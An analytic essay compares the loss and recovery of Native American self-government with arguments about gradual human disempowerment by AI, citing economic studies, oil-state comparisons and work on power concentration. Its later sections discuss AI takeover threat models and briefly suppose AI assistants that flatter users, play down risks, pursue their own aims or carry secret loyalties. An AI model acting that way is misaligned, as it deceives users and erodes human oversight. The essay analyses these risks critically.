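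Parents often resisted sending their children to the schools. In 1893 Congress allowed officials to withhold rations from families who kept their children at home. In 1895 the army imprisoned 19 Hopi men on Alcatraz Island, partly because they opposed the schools.

The schools damaged tribal government as well as families. In many nations, future leaders learned their duties from older relatives, through ceremonies and speeches in their own language. A child who came home at 18 speaking only English had missed that training. It is hard to measure how much this weakened particular governments, because allotment and poverty also weakened them at the time. The schools also helped Native people organize across nations, which the founders did not intend. Children from different nations met there and learned a common language, and some former students helped found the Society of American Indians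 in 1911, one of the first national organizations run by Native people.

Cornell and Kalt cite later research in which tribes that used their own languages more tended to do better in business and public administration. This is evidence against the belief, held by supporters of the schools, that Native people had to give up their cultures to prosper. The Navajo and the White Mountain Apache still used their own languages widely in 2000, when about three-quarters of adults on both reservations spoke a language other than English at home.

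### The Six Nations council

Governments also replaced councils directly. The Six Nations of the Grand River live in southern Ontario, on what is left of a tract Britain granted them in 1784 for their help in the American Revolution. A council of hereditary chiefs governed them, and senior women of each clan chose the chiefs and could remove them.

In the early 1920s the council argued that the Six Nations were allies of the British Crown and not subjects of Canada. Its speaker, Deskaheh, traveled to Geneva in 1923 to make this case to the League of Nations. Ireland, Estonia, Panama and Persia showed some interest, but Britain persuaded the League to drop the matter.

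Canada's cabinet then ordered the Six Nations to elect a council under the Indian Act, the statute that governs reserves. In October 1924 a federal official arrived with mounted police and announced that the chiefs' council no longer had authority. The police also took beaded wampum belts that recorded the council's laws and treaties. The community was already divided, and some members, including veterans of the First World War, had wanted elections. But Canada settled the dispute by force while the council was challenging its authority abroad. Women also lost their role in government, because they could not vote in Indian Act elections until 1951.

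The chiefs kept meeting, and the Six Nations still have two councils. When protesters occupied a housing development in nearby Caledonia in 2006, officials had to work out which council to negotiate with. Divisions like this can make it harder for a people to get an agreement, even when the other side is willing.

### Bands forced to share a reservation

The economist Christian Dippel measured the long-term harm from such divisions in the United States. In many tribes, the bands shared a language and customs, but each governed itself. The government often put several of these bands on one reservation to free up land and save money on administration.

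Dippel (2011), in *Forced Coexistence and Economic Development*, classed a reservation as "forced" if it brought together bands that had previously governed themselves. He identified these reservations using anthropologists' records of which tribes had been politically united before the reservations, and histories of which bands ended up on each one. In the 2000 census, income per person was about 30 percent lower on forced reservations than on others, after he adjusted for location, natural resources, size, casinos and other differences. Average income per person across reservations was $10,357, so the gap amounted to thousands of dollars a year. Dippel (2014), the published version, found a gap of the same size.

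The bands that ended up sharing might have been weaker or poorer to begin with. Dippel illustrates this with a small bargaining model. Say two bands hold land worth 100, and each reservation takes 20 of it. Settlers get 60 if there are two reservations and 80 if there is one. The bands will get separate reservations only if they can make the government lose at least another 20 when they have to share. In the table, each unit of loss they cause the government takes 0.8 from each band, and having to share a government is as bad for each band as losing 5.

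| | Land worth 100 | Land worth 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of one reservation | 20 | 10 |
| Cost the bands must impose to get two | 20 | 10 |
| What each band gets by resisting | 20 − 16 = 4 | 10 − 8 = 2 |
| What each band gets by sharing | 10 − 5 = 5 | 5 − 5 = 0 |
| Result | One shared reservation | Two reservations |

Bands on valuable land, and bands that would lose more by resisting, are therefore more likely to end up together. To separate this from the effect of sharing a government, Dippel used the mining rushes of the nineteenth century. Ore made the government keener to clear land, but the tribes had not built their economies on mining, so whether a band's territory held ore had little to do with how capable the band was. The gap looked much the same when he relied only on differences due to mining. A rush might also have done lasting damage through hunger and disease, but he found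 only a slight sign of this in the heights of about 12,000 Native Americans in the 1890s.

Large tribes often got several reservations, some of which combined independent bands and some of which did not. The gap also appears between these two kinds of reservation within a single tribe, so differences in culture between tribes cannot explain it.

The gap was small in 1990, and faster growth on the other reservations over the next ten years accounts for about two-thirds of the difference in 2000. Tribes had been taking over their own administration from federal officials since the mid-1980s. Quarrels between factions did more harm once councils had real power than when the BIA made most decisions. The councils set up under the 1934 Indian Reorganization Act made this worse because they often controlled lawmaking, administration and the courts at once, so a faction that won an election could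 control nearly everything.

Dippel's evidence on how conflict lowers income is weaker. He counted newspaper stories about disputes on each reservation and found more where bands had been independent. He adjusted for total coverage, but reporters do not cover all reservations equally well. He ruled out some other explanations, including differences in federal programs and more ambitious people moving away.

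### Why self-government came back

The federal government began returning power to tribes around 1970. At the time, the United States had the strongest army in the world and 203 million people, of whom only about 800,000 were Native American.

One reason is that termination had failed. The Menominee of Wisconsin had owned a sawmill and a hospital, and paid for many of their own services. After Congress ended their federal status in 1961, the hospital closed and the former reservation became the state's poorest county. Congress restored their status in 1973. But the failure of termination explains only why the government stopped terminating tribes, not why it didn't go back to running reservations through the Bureau of Indian Affairs, as it had for decades.

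Tribes wanted a different policy, and by then they were better able to press for it. The Economic Opportunity Act of 1964, part of President Lyndon Johnson's campaign against poverty, sent money directly to tribal governments instead of through the Bureau of Indian Affairs. Tribes hired staff and learned to run programs. Johnson called for Indian "self-determination" in 1968, two years before Nixon did so in his message to Congress.

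Protest added pressure. Native activists occupied the disused prison on Alcatraz from November 1969 to June 1971, and reporters covered it around the world. Cornell and Kalt also credit activists who took over the BIA's Washington offices, which they date to 1970. That takeover happened in November 1972, so it may have helped pass the 1975 self-determination act but cannot have prompted Nixon's message. In the same years, court victories such as the Boldt decision made it harder for governments to ignore tribes.

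Votes mattered less, since Native Americans were more than 10 percent of the electorate in only three states in 2010 (Alaska, Oklahoma and New Mexico), according to Cornell and Kalt. They have occasionally decided close Senate races. In 2000 Senator Slade Gorton of Washington, who had fought the tribes over fishing rights, lost by fewer than 2,300 votes. In 2002 Senator Tim Johnson of South Dakota won by 524 votes, with over 90 percent support on some reservations. Such results give tribes some influence over particular senators, but they are too rare to explain a national policy that has lasted half a century.

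Public opinion about race had also changed. The civil rights movement made it harder to defend ruling a people without its consent, and European empires were giving up their colonies. The best evidence for this explanation is a series of changes in other countries, which the failure of American termination cannot account for entirely. In 1970, after protests, Canada dropped a plan to abolish Indian status. New Zealand created the Waitangi Tribunal in 1975, Australia passed a land rights act for the Northern Territory in 1976, and Greenland got home rule in 1979. Activists in different countries learned from one another, though, so the effects of changed beliefs and better organization are hard to separate.

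Self-determination also required little sacrifice from the majority. Non-Indians already owned most of the land that allotment had opened, and the 1975 act mainly let tribes run programs the government was already paying for. Federal spending on Indian affairs, adjusted for inflation, peaked in the mid-1970s and then fell. This helps explain why the policy survived. Termination's failure and pressure from tribes and their allies better explain why it began, since leaving tribes alone would have required little sacrifice in 1950 too, yet Congress chose termination.

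### A policy both parties could support

Cornell and Kalt argue that self-determination lasted because liberals and conservatives liked it for different reasons. Many liberals saw it as a way to secure civil rights and make up for past wrongs, while many conservatives liked self-reliance and local government and wanted a smaller role for Washington. Cornell and Kalt call the result a political equilibrium, meaning that neither party had enough reason to overturn it.

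They tested this by counting the sponsors of Indian bills in Congress by party from 1973 to 2010, since few of these bills came to a recorded vote. Democrats held about 56 percent of the seats but supplied about 74 percent of the sponsors of bills to improve social conditions, mostly through spending. Support for self-determination bills was more even, with Republicans holding 42 percent of the seats up to 1998 and supplying half the sponsors.

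After 1998 the Republican share of sponsors for self-determination bills fell sharply, although the party held more seats. Cornell and Kalt had only 41 such bills over the whole period, about one a year, so a few bills with many sponsors could change the totals a good deal. They warned in 2010 that the next Republican Congress might end the self-determination policy, and an abstract of their paper linked the danger to that year's change in party control.

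So far the forecast has been wrong. Republicans took control of the House in January 2011, and the next year that House voted unanimously for the HEARTH Act, which lets tribes lease their trust land without federal approval for each lease. In 2020 President Trump signed a law that made it easier for tribes to run Interior Department programs under self-governance agreements. Cornell and Kalt had a stronger case about money, where the parties had always differed more.

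### Policy and budgets in 2025 and 2026

The second Trump administration says it supports tribal self-government. *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, an Indian Affairs web page, promises to protect tribal sovereignty and reduce bureaucracy. Most of its first examples concern faster payments from the estates of people who died owning trust land, including a record $66 million in one month. These payments help heirs but give tribes no new power.

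The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting group that Trump created in January 2025, canceled federal funding that tribes were counting on. Brookings' *DOGE’s impact in Indian Country* (2026) puts the loss to tribes and Native organizations at nearly $470 million. Abourezk (2026), in *Study*, reports that this covered 1,597 contracts and awards, an average of roughly $294,000 each, which could pay for several jobs in a small tribe. Climate projects also lost funding, according to ABC News' *DOGE cuts cost tribes $470M, gutting funding for climate projects* (2026).

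In May 2025 the White House also asked Congress to cut $617 million from BIA programs that support tribal governments. Republicans on the House committee that writes spending bills rejected most of that cut. The committee's chairman, Tom Cole of Oklahoma, is a citizen of the Chickasaw Nation. Congress had already approved most of the Indian Health Service's money a year ahead, so its clinics stayed open during the 43-day government shutdown in the autumn of 2025.

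The laws that let tribes govern themselves are still in place, but they do not require Congress or the president to keep funding what tribes do. Canceling an award may close the program it funded, even though the tribe keeps its legal authority.

### Income after self-determination

Incomes on reservations grew quickly after tribes took over more of their own affairs. Cornell and Kalt compare typical household incomes in the 1990 and 2000 censuses, adjusted for inflation.

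| | Growth in household income, 1990–2000 |
|---|---|
| Reservations without casinos | 33% |
| Reservations with casinos | 24% |
| United States | 4% |

Neither casinos nor federal aid can be the main reason for the growth, since reservations without casinos did at least as well and federal aid had been falling. But growth started from a low base, and in 2000 Indian households on reservations still had an average income of about $24,000, compared with about $42,000 for the country as a whole.

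Cornell and Kalt attribute the 15-year delay between the 1975 act and the growth of the 1990s to tribes having begun with little money, little experience of government and constitutions that others had written for them. Many rewrote those constitutions and built courts in the 1980s. In the late 1970s the Citizen Potawatomi Nation in Oklahoma had two and a half acres of trust land and $550 in the bank. By 2010 it owned a bank, a large food store and more than 4,000 acres.

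These figures do not prove that self-government caused the growth, because the censuses compare all reservations before and after. Dippel found that the reservations that benefited in the 1990s were mainly those without forced coexistence, which gives the explanation more support. The finding also suggests that handing over power is not enough if a people cannot agree on how to use it.

Incomes still differ widely between tribes. Marginal Revolution's *Why Some US Indian Reservations Prosper While Others Struggle* (2026) summarizes work by the economist Thomas Stratmann on 123 tribal nations, where the median income of Native households ranges from about $20,000 to over $130,000. Stratmann attributes most of this variation to the quality of institutions, such as clear rules about property and business. Richer tribes can also afford better courts and more lawyers, so income probably explains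 some of the difference in institutions.

### Community control and youth suicide

Self-government can be judged by more than income. The psychologists Chandler and Lalonde studied suicide among young people in nearly 200 First Nations communities in British Columbia. From 1987 to 1992, the rate among First Nations people aged 15 to 24 was about 108 per 100,000 a year, compared with 24 for all young people in the province. But more than half of the communities had no youth suicides in those years, while a few had extremely high rates.

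To find what the safer communities had in common, Chandler and Lalonde recorded whether each one had pursued its land claims early, won a measure of self-government, had a building for cultural activities, and controlled its schools, its health services, and its police and fire services. Communities with none of these six features had a youth suicide rate of 137.5 per 100,000, while those with all six had no youth suicides. Of the six, self-government was associated with the largest difference, with a rate of 18 per 100,000 in communities that had it and 121 in those that didn't.

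These rates are based on small numbers. About 2,200 young people lived in self-governing communities, so a rate of 18 over five years means about two deaths. At the rate elsewhere, there would have been about 13. The difference is large, but a single bad year in one community could have changed it considerably.

Chandler and Lalonde repeated the study for 1993 to 2000 and got similar results, which makes chance a less likely explanation. They added two features, a council on which women held most of the seats and local control of child welfare, and both were associated with lower suicide rates. Suicide correlated only weakly (0.11) with a combined measure of poverty, although the poverty data were rough.

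Cause and effect are harder to establish because self-government never appeared without other features from the list, and every self-governing community had a long history of land claims. A community with trusted leaders and few family crises may be both better at winning self-government and safer for its children. Taking over a school might not help a community that lacked those strengths.

Chandler and Lalonde believe the features protect people by keeping a culture continuous, so that young people can see a past and a future for themselves. *Cultural continuity, traditional Indigenous language, and diabetes in Alberta First Nations* points out that the features may instead measure local control. This criticism is convincing, because running a fire service is not especially traditional. It also makes Chandler and Lalonde's study more relevant to self-government than their own theory did.

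### Faster growth under state courts

Public Law 280, passed in 1953 during the termination period, seems to have made tribal members better off even though it took away some of their self-government. It gave some states authority over crimes and private lawsuits on reservations without asking the tribes. A bank that lent money to a tribal member there could then sue in state court if the member did not repay.

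The economist Terry Anderson, who co-developed the raid-or-trade model, studied the effects with Dominic Parker in *Sovereignty, Credible Commitments, and Economic Prosperity on American Indian Reservations* (2008). They argue that outsiders hesitate to do business where a tribal government could change the rules or its court has few past decisions to go by. This is the commitment problem in reverse, with the tribe as the party that cannot bind itself. They compared 71 reservations between 1969 and 1999. Income per person grew 35 percentage points more on the 22 under state jurisdiction than on the other 49, or 31 points more after adjusting for land, education and the surrounding economy.

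Critics objected that the data began 16 years after the law, and that Congress might have chosen tribes that were already more involved in the market economy. Anderson and Parker (2017), in *Lessons in Fiscal Federalism from American Indian Nations*, answered with BIA records going back to 1915. On 49 reservations with complete data, the two groups had similar incomes up to 1945, and the gap had appeared by 1969. They estimated the benefit of state jurisdiction at about $1,200 to $2,800 per person a year, in 2010 dollars, compared with a rise of about $8,400 in average incomes since the 1940s.

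This is a good answer to the objection that the favored tribes were richer to start with. It cannot rule out other causes between 1945 and 1969, when many people left reservations for city jobs and the states around the Public Law 280 reservations were changing quickly. Anderson and Parker adjusted for average income in each state, but only 14 of the 49 reservations were under state jurisdiction, so a few of them could strongly affect the result.

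A reply in ICT, a Native news outlet, gives reason to doubt that state courts could have had this effect. Tribes are the most important businesses on most reservations, and most courts have held that Public Law 280 did not let anyone sue a tribe in state court. The law could still have made it easier to lend to individual members and their firms. *Legal Institutions, Credit Markets, and Economic Activity*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland working paper, supports this possibility by linking state courts on reservations to stronger small business credit markets.

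The law had drawbacks that income figures don't measure. Anderson and Parker cite a study by Carole Goldberg and Heather Singleton, who interviewed about 350 residents and officials at 17 reservation sites. Residents under state jurisdiction generally thought less of their police and courts than residents elsewhere did, and some were reluctant to report crimes to outside police. The researchers did not choose the sites at random, but their findings fit the objections many tribes had made to the law.

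### Can self-government and prosperity pull apart?

People on reservations under Public Law 280 seem to have become somewhat richer while their tribes lost part of their authority, which is a mild form of relative disempowerment. But the law changed only one part of government, and state courts may make it easier to get loans even though federal management is bad for forests. Anderson and Parker argue that federal control of tribal land and natural resources has held incomes back, and the tribes that took over their own forestry got better prices for their timber.

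The apparent benefit also came from a court that outsiders trusted, which a tribe can build itself. The Citizen Potawatomi courts have attracted tens of millions of dollars in investment, and a neighboring non-Indian town chose to use them for its municipal cases instead of state courts. Small tribes may find this too expensive, but they could share a court with other tribes or agree to use state courts only for business contracts. Either way, the tribe would choose which power to share and could bargain over the terms.

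Anderson and Parker favor giving tribes that choice. Since 1968 a state has needed a tribe's consent to take on new authority under Public Law 280, and no tribe had consented by the time Anderson and Parker wrote. Some states would accept only full authority over crimes and lawsuits together, so tribes may have refused even if they saw some use for state courts. Their refusals suggest that they did not think better access to credit was worth giving up that much control.

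## What human influence rests on, and what AI changes

US tribes could refuse state jurisdiction after 1968 because a statute required their consent. Citizens of a modern democracy have legal protections too, but they also have leverage that most tribes had lost by 1900, because the state cannot function unless they work, pay taxes, staff its offices and army, and obey most laws without being forced. If AI could take their place, people might keep their votes while governments had less reason to listen to them.

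The argument for gradual disempowerment starts from this possibility. Kulveit and colleagues set it out in six steps.

1. Economies, governments and cultures mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People influence them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because these systems run on human work and thought.
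3. As AI replaces people, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful behavior, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Losses spread. A company that grows richer can lobby for laws that make it richer still, for instance.
6. If enough of these losses happen together, people will no longer control resources or decisions, and may eventually struggle to survive.

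This can happen even if no AI system seeks power or disobeys anyone. Businesses and governments each hand over a little more to AI because it is cheaper or better, and those that hold back lose to their rivals.

### Do governments serve people because they need them?

Kulveit and colleagues look at three things citizens provide: taxes, security and law. A government that lives on taxes from wages gains when its people are healthy and educated. A government that relies on human soldiers cannot count on them to obey every order. In August 1991, Soviet commandos declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup they were supposed to support soon collapsed. Officials and judges also use their own judgment when they apply the law. AI could generate the profits that a government taxes, do much of the work of the police and army, and draft and interpret legislation.

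Retired people are a problem for this argument because they do little paid work and don't serve in the army, yet gain a great deal from politics. *Gerontocracy, Retirement, and Social Security* explains this with a model in which political pressure takes time, so people who could earn little by working have more time for lobbying. By that reasoning, people who lost their jobs to AI might become more active and more successful in politics.

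The same model allows another explanation. Almost everyone expects to be old one day, so workers who vote for generous pensions are partly voting for themselves. The owner of an AI company has no similar reason to expect to become an unemployed clerk. Retired people also live in countries that still depend on the work of their children, who would object if the government abandoned their parents. The success of retired people shows that individuals can have influence without working, but not that a whole population could.

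*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, an essay that mostly agrees with Kulveit and colleagues, doubts that human influence depends much on taxes. It puts more weight on people's ability to stop working or rebel, which AI would also weaken. The essay also responds to the economist Tyler Cowen, who asked when humans were ever in control. It concedes that no single group was in charge, but argues that governments and businesses that failed people badly enough used to break down because they couldn't function without those people.

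### The comparison with oil states

Some governments already depend much less than others on their people's work. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares a future AI economy with countries that depend on oil or minerals for income. Economists speak of a "resource curse" because such countries often grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. A ruler whose money comes from these resources has little financial reason to build schools. Drago and Laine similarly expect governments and companies to lose their incentive to invest in people once AI does the work.

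One of their examples is the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has minerals worth over $24 trillion and where almost three-quarters of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. This is weak evidence because most of those minerals are still in the ground and earn nothing, and the country has suffered long wars.

Oman and Equatorial Guinea make a better comparison. Both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and one autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's circle kept most of the money. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who argue that oil-rich rulers spend more on their people when they fear a revolt. Oman's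 sultan took power during a rebellion in the south of the country.

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the comparison with oil states carelessly. It names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples and claims that most citizens of such states live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Oil income allows rulers to neglect their people, but not all of them do.

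Norway is the hopeful case because it is still a democracy, even though its oil fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, over $300,000 for each resident. Drago and Laine cite a study which found that most states became less democratic after they discovered oil, but states that already had fairly strong democracies did not. If AI affects states the way oil does, the United States and Europe have a good chance of avoiding the worst effects.

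Drago and Laine think AI will be harder to manage than oil. Oil runs out, so even a greedy ruler has some reason to develop other industries, and it cannot staff an army or a tax office. They also doubt that people could threaten a revolt against a government with AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones. Their point about staff seems the most important. Norway's government stopped needing some of its citizens' taxes, but it still needed Norwegians as soldiers, officials, nurses and engineers. Its experience shows that a democracy can survive when its government stops needing its people in one way, but no government has yet stopped needing them altogether.

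### Living well without much say

People can become richer and still suffer relative disempowerment. Suppose an economy produces 100 a year, of which workers receive 60 and the owners of capital 40. AI takes over all the work and raises output to 1,000. The government taxes a tenth of this and divides it among the former workers, who now receive 100 instead of 60. They are two-thirds richer, but their share of the economy has dropped from 60 percent to 10 percent, and they can no longer strike for more.

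Now suppose data centers and robot factories compete with people for land and energy, and this triples the price of everything the former workers buy. Their 100 buys only what 33 bought before, so they are much poorer than when they had jobs. If they can no longer afford enough food or housing, they have reached absolute disempowerment.

| | Workers' income | Share of output | Income at the old prices |
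|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 60 | 60% | 60 |
| After AI, prices unchanged | 100 | 10% | 100 |
| After AI, prices tripled | 100 | 10% | 33 |

Kulveit and colleagues apply the same distinction to government. In the relative form, crime is low, public services work well and elections continue. But politicians rely on AI to make and interpret the law, and the police can stop a protest before it starts. In the absolute form, people must obey rules they cannot understand, and the state treats them as a security risk or a nuisance.

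Kulveit and colleagues present relative disempowerment as the less extreme outcome and give Indigenous cultures in North America as their example. On the Great Plains, however, absolute disempowerment came first. People went hungry there in the 1870s and 1880s, about a century before the livelier but marginal culture that the paper describes.

Tribes have also regained control of many of their own affairs without gaining much say in how the United States is run. People in an AI economy could likewise lose most of their influence over national policy and still run their own towns and schools, if someone funded them.

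*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes how much influence people have at a given time from their chance of ever regaining it. The tribes show why both matter, since they had very little power in 1950 but many had begun to recover it within 30 years.

### Would the owners lose too?

In the example above, people still receive all of the economy's output because AI systems earn nothing for themselves. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* bases a detailed objection on this point. If wages disappear, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition from new copies might keep those wages low, and governments could take more than half in tax and give the money to people. Humans with money would also still decide which films, songs and ideas sold well.

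The objection is strongest for people at the top of government and business. If AI systems do what their operators want, it is hard to see how the president of the United States or the head of an AI company would lose power to them. These people are few, so they could make agreements with one another, and they could ask a truthful AI whether they were about to lose control. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* guesses that a gradual loss of power by everyone while AI stays obedient is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that does not do what people want.

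*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* suggests that the owners could lose anyway, because an owner who insists on approving every decision will be slower than one who lets the AI decide, and owners who keep real control will go out of business. But *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that an owner can leave every decision to the AI and still collect the profit, so competition may force owners to stop managing the business without forcing them to give it up. That seems right, as long as the AI keeps working for the owner and the law keeps protecting the owner's claim to the business.

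*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also tries to build the best case against its own view, a scenario in which AI systems partly pursue their own aims but are not hostile. Companies sell assistants that flatter their users, and most customers come to prefer an assistant that plays down distant risks. People who object use AI less and start fewer businesses, so their share of the economy shrinks. Many of the others decide it is fine for AI to spend resources on its own projects. This is possible, but only if large numbers of people ignore good evidence about their own interests for years.

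The objection holds much better for people who own capital than for people who live on wages. In the United States, the richest tenth of households own roughly nine-tenths of all shares. If power passes from workers to shareholders, most people lose it, even though humanity as a whole keeps it.

### Small groups with large AI workforces

Rose Hadshar, who studies the concentration of power at the research organization Forethought, said in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi that anyone who wants to stage a coup, invade a country or run a company like Amazon currently needs many other people to cooperate, and some may refuse. She expects AI to remove this limit, which might benefit a small group. Money would also buy work much faster, because a company can copy an AI system in moments but cannot quickly find and train a million people.

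She describes three ways power could become concentrated, and expects them to reinforce one another. People may seize power deliberately, wealth may flow to whoever owns the AI, and the public may find it harder to understand what is going on. In her example, the United States has no coup and still holds elections, but small groups in each party choose the candidates with the help of biased AI systems. Nobody has a job, so candidates compete by offering larger payments from the state, and voters are content because they are getting richer. A few people decide foreign policy and what the country invests in.

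Measures against one danger can increase another. For instance, auditors might check AI models for secret loyalties to prevent a company from using its models to take over a government. But the same check would stop a company from secretly preparing its models to shut down if a government misused them. Stricter government control of the laboratories would have the opposite drawback.

Hadshar said in December 2025 that if AI stopped improving then, she would worry only about moderate concentration of power. AI has improved a great deal since, but her extreme scenario still depends on systems that can do nearly all human work.

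### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička objects mainly to the idea that losses spread unchecked. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that makes matters worse. People who lose out from a new technology often organize against it. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike partly over AI. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organize than the Luddites did.

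Jedlička also doubts that any loss of influence would be the same everywhere. The European Union has stronger protections for workers and stricter AI laws than the United States, while China's Communist Party tightly controls both companies and public debate. The largest shock might come before the technology does, if people react strongly to what they expect AI to do. He calls this a "social singularity".

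He is probably right that a smooth and peaceful decline is unlikely, but resistance can fail. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites, and the machines stayed. Kulveit and colleagues also mention revolt, but expect AI to help governments predict and prevent it. Hollywood's writers did better than the Luddites because studios still needed their scripts. People who want to limit AI therefore have more power to do so before it can replace them.

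*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, by contrast, argues that because the change would be gradual, people could learn from its early stages and respond later, with help from better AI. That would work if they kept the power to respond. The nations that lost their land through a series of small cessions also had time to see what was happening, but each cession left them weaker.

### How much do employers still need people?

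Workers in the United States are receiving a smaller share of the economy. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, December 2026) reports that employee pay and benefits came to 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, and that the year is on course to be the first below half since records began in 1929. Kulveit and colleagues put labor's share higher, at "around 60%", because they use a broader measure. Employees' share was falling long before AI could do office work.

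US white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs, according to a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US (Axios, November 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). The country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, mostly because employers hired fewer people rather than because they laid workers off. The study names AI as a possible cause, but AI cannot be the whole explanation, because the decline began when AI could do much less than it can now and many technology companies had overhired during the pandemic.

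Other figures show little sign that employers can do without people. *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (HRD America, December 2026) puts unemployment at 4.0 percent. Mittal, Ceppas de Castro and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, successful forecasters and the public what they expected by 2030. In every group, the typical respondent expected AI to advance substantially but the share of people in the labor force to fall only slightly, about as much as an aging population would explain. These forecasts may be too cautious, since most forecasters have underestimated AI's recent progress.

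Income is also a poor measure of bargaining power. A small group of workers can have a lot of leverage if nobody can replace them. In October 2024, about 45,000 dockworkers closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days and won a raise of about 62 percent over six years. Their new contract also limited automation. If port operators could have run the cranes without them, the strike would have achieved much less.

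AI laboratories may be the first employers to need far fewer people. In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within days. AI now writes most of the leading laboratories' code, so a similar threat might worry a board less.

Researchers are still hard to replace entirely, although AI can already choose experiments well. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (October 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on eight open-ended research tasks, and it used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task. But when Epoch AI (October 2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one, one achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and the other 2 percent. People still supply some of the important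 ideas, which gives them some say over what the laboratories build.

### Promises from AI companies

Companies have made promises about AI while governments and employees can still put pressure on them. On September 29, 2026, companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31.

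Outside auditors may find problems that a company would rather hide. But the commitments are voluntary, so a company that breaks them risks its reputation and the government's goodwill more than a penalty in court. The public is not a party to the accord and has no obvious way to enforce it. The European Union's AI rules are stronger in this respect because they are law.

A promise by a single company is weaker still. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026) reports that the organizers of a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" cited this decision. A company that pauses alone loses customers and investors to its rivals and cannot be sure that anyone else will stop. It loses more as the race gets closer, so the pledge is hardest to keep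 when it would matter most. The same commitment problem undermined treaties with Indigenous nations, except that here the pressure to break the promise comes from competitors.

Hadshar suggests that AI might one day make promises easier to keep, because the parties could build systems to enforce a deal forever. Whether this is technically possible is unclear. Such systems would help ordinary people only if they took part in the deal, and she worries that a few powerful states would use them to divide the world's resources permanently among themselves.

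### Would a basic income be a right?

A universal basic income is a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work. If AI takes most jobs, the payments could keep people out of poverty. Kulveit and colleagues warn that they would also change who depends on whom, because a government that once relied on taxing its citizens' wages would instead be supporting them with the profits of AI.

Much would depend on whether people had a secure right to the money or received whatever the government chose to pay that year. Alaska has paid almost every resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. State law set the amount by formula, so many residents saw the dividend as a right. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of it, and in 2017 the state's supreme court ruled that the dividend needed the legislature's approval each year, like other spending. Alaska's constitution protects the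 fund's principal but not the dividend.

A payment can also be secure in practice without being a legal right. In 1960 the US Supreme Court held that workers have no property right to future Social Security pensions, so Congress can reduce them. It has rarely done so because older people vote in large numbers. A basic income would have even more recipients, and politicians would find it dangerous to cut as long as elections were fair and decided who governed. But as in Hadshar's scenario, voters could win larger payments and still lose control of everything else.

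*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* argues that governments should tax AI early, before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. Governments could measure and tax the use of tokens, the small pieces of text that an AI model processes. Acting early makes sense because voters and workers may have less leverage later, but a later legislature could repeal the tax. Drago and Laine add that a country that taxed AI heavily to pay for a basic income might fall behind countries that did not.

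*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* raises a different problem with acting early. It argues that people usually have to force such bargains on the powerful, and that American voters are anxious about AI but have not yet turned against it in large numbers. Strong demand for a basic income would probably come only after many people had lost their jobs, and by then they would have less to bargain with. A law passed now could reduce this problem by starting payments automatically if employment fell below a set level. Opponents would then have to repeal a promise that people already knew about.

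Giving people shares in AI companies, or in a public fund that owned them, might be safer than a yearly payment from the budget. But citizens would have to be able to control a national fund's managers for it to protect them as well as casino dividends protect the Eastern Cherokee.

### Who could act for people in general?

In an AP-NORC poll (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, October 2026), 64 percent of US adults said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and 8 percent said it was developing too slowly. But no organization can bargain with AI companies on behalf of everyone. Unions represent their members, and governments represent their own citizens and compete with one another for AI investment.

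Public Citizen and other nonprofits have sued five companies to block further development of the most advanced models, according to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, November 2026). The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices, which are poorly suited to deciding how fast the world should develop AI. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Such an agreement would need support from the United States and China, which both have strong reasons to continue developing it.

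People's interests also differ. Jedlička imagines workers, suppliers and investors whose income comes from the AI industry becoming a bloc that defends it against the people it harms. Many people would have reasons to support both sides. A clerk who fears losing a job to AI may also have a pension invested in AI companies. AI companies could reduce opposition by offering some groups jobs, shares or free services, much as American officials made separate deals with the chiefs who were willing to sign.

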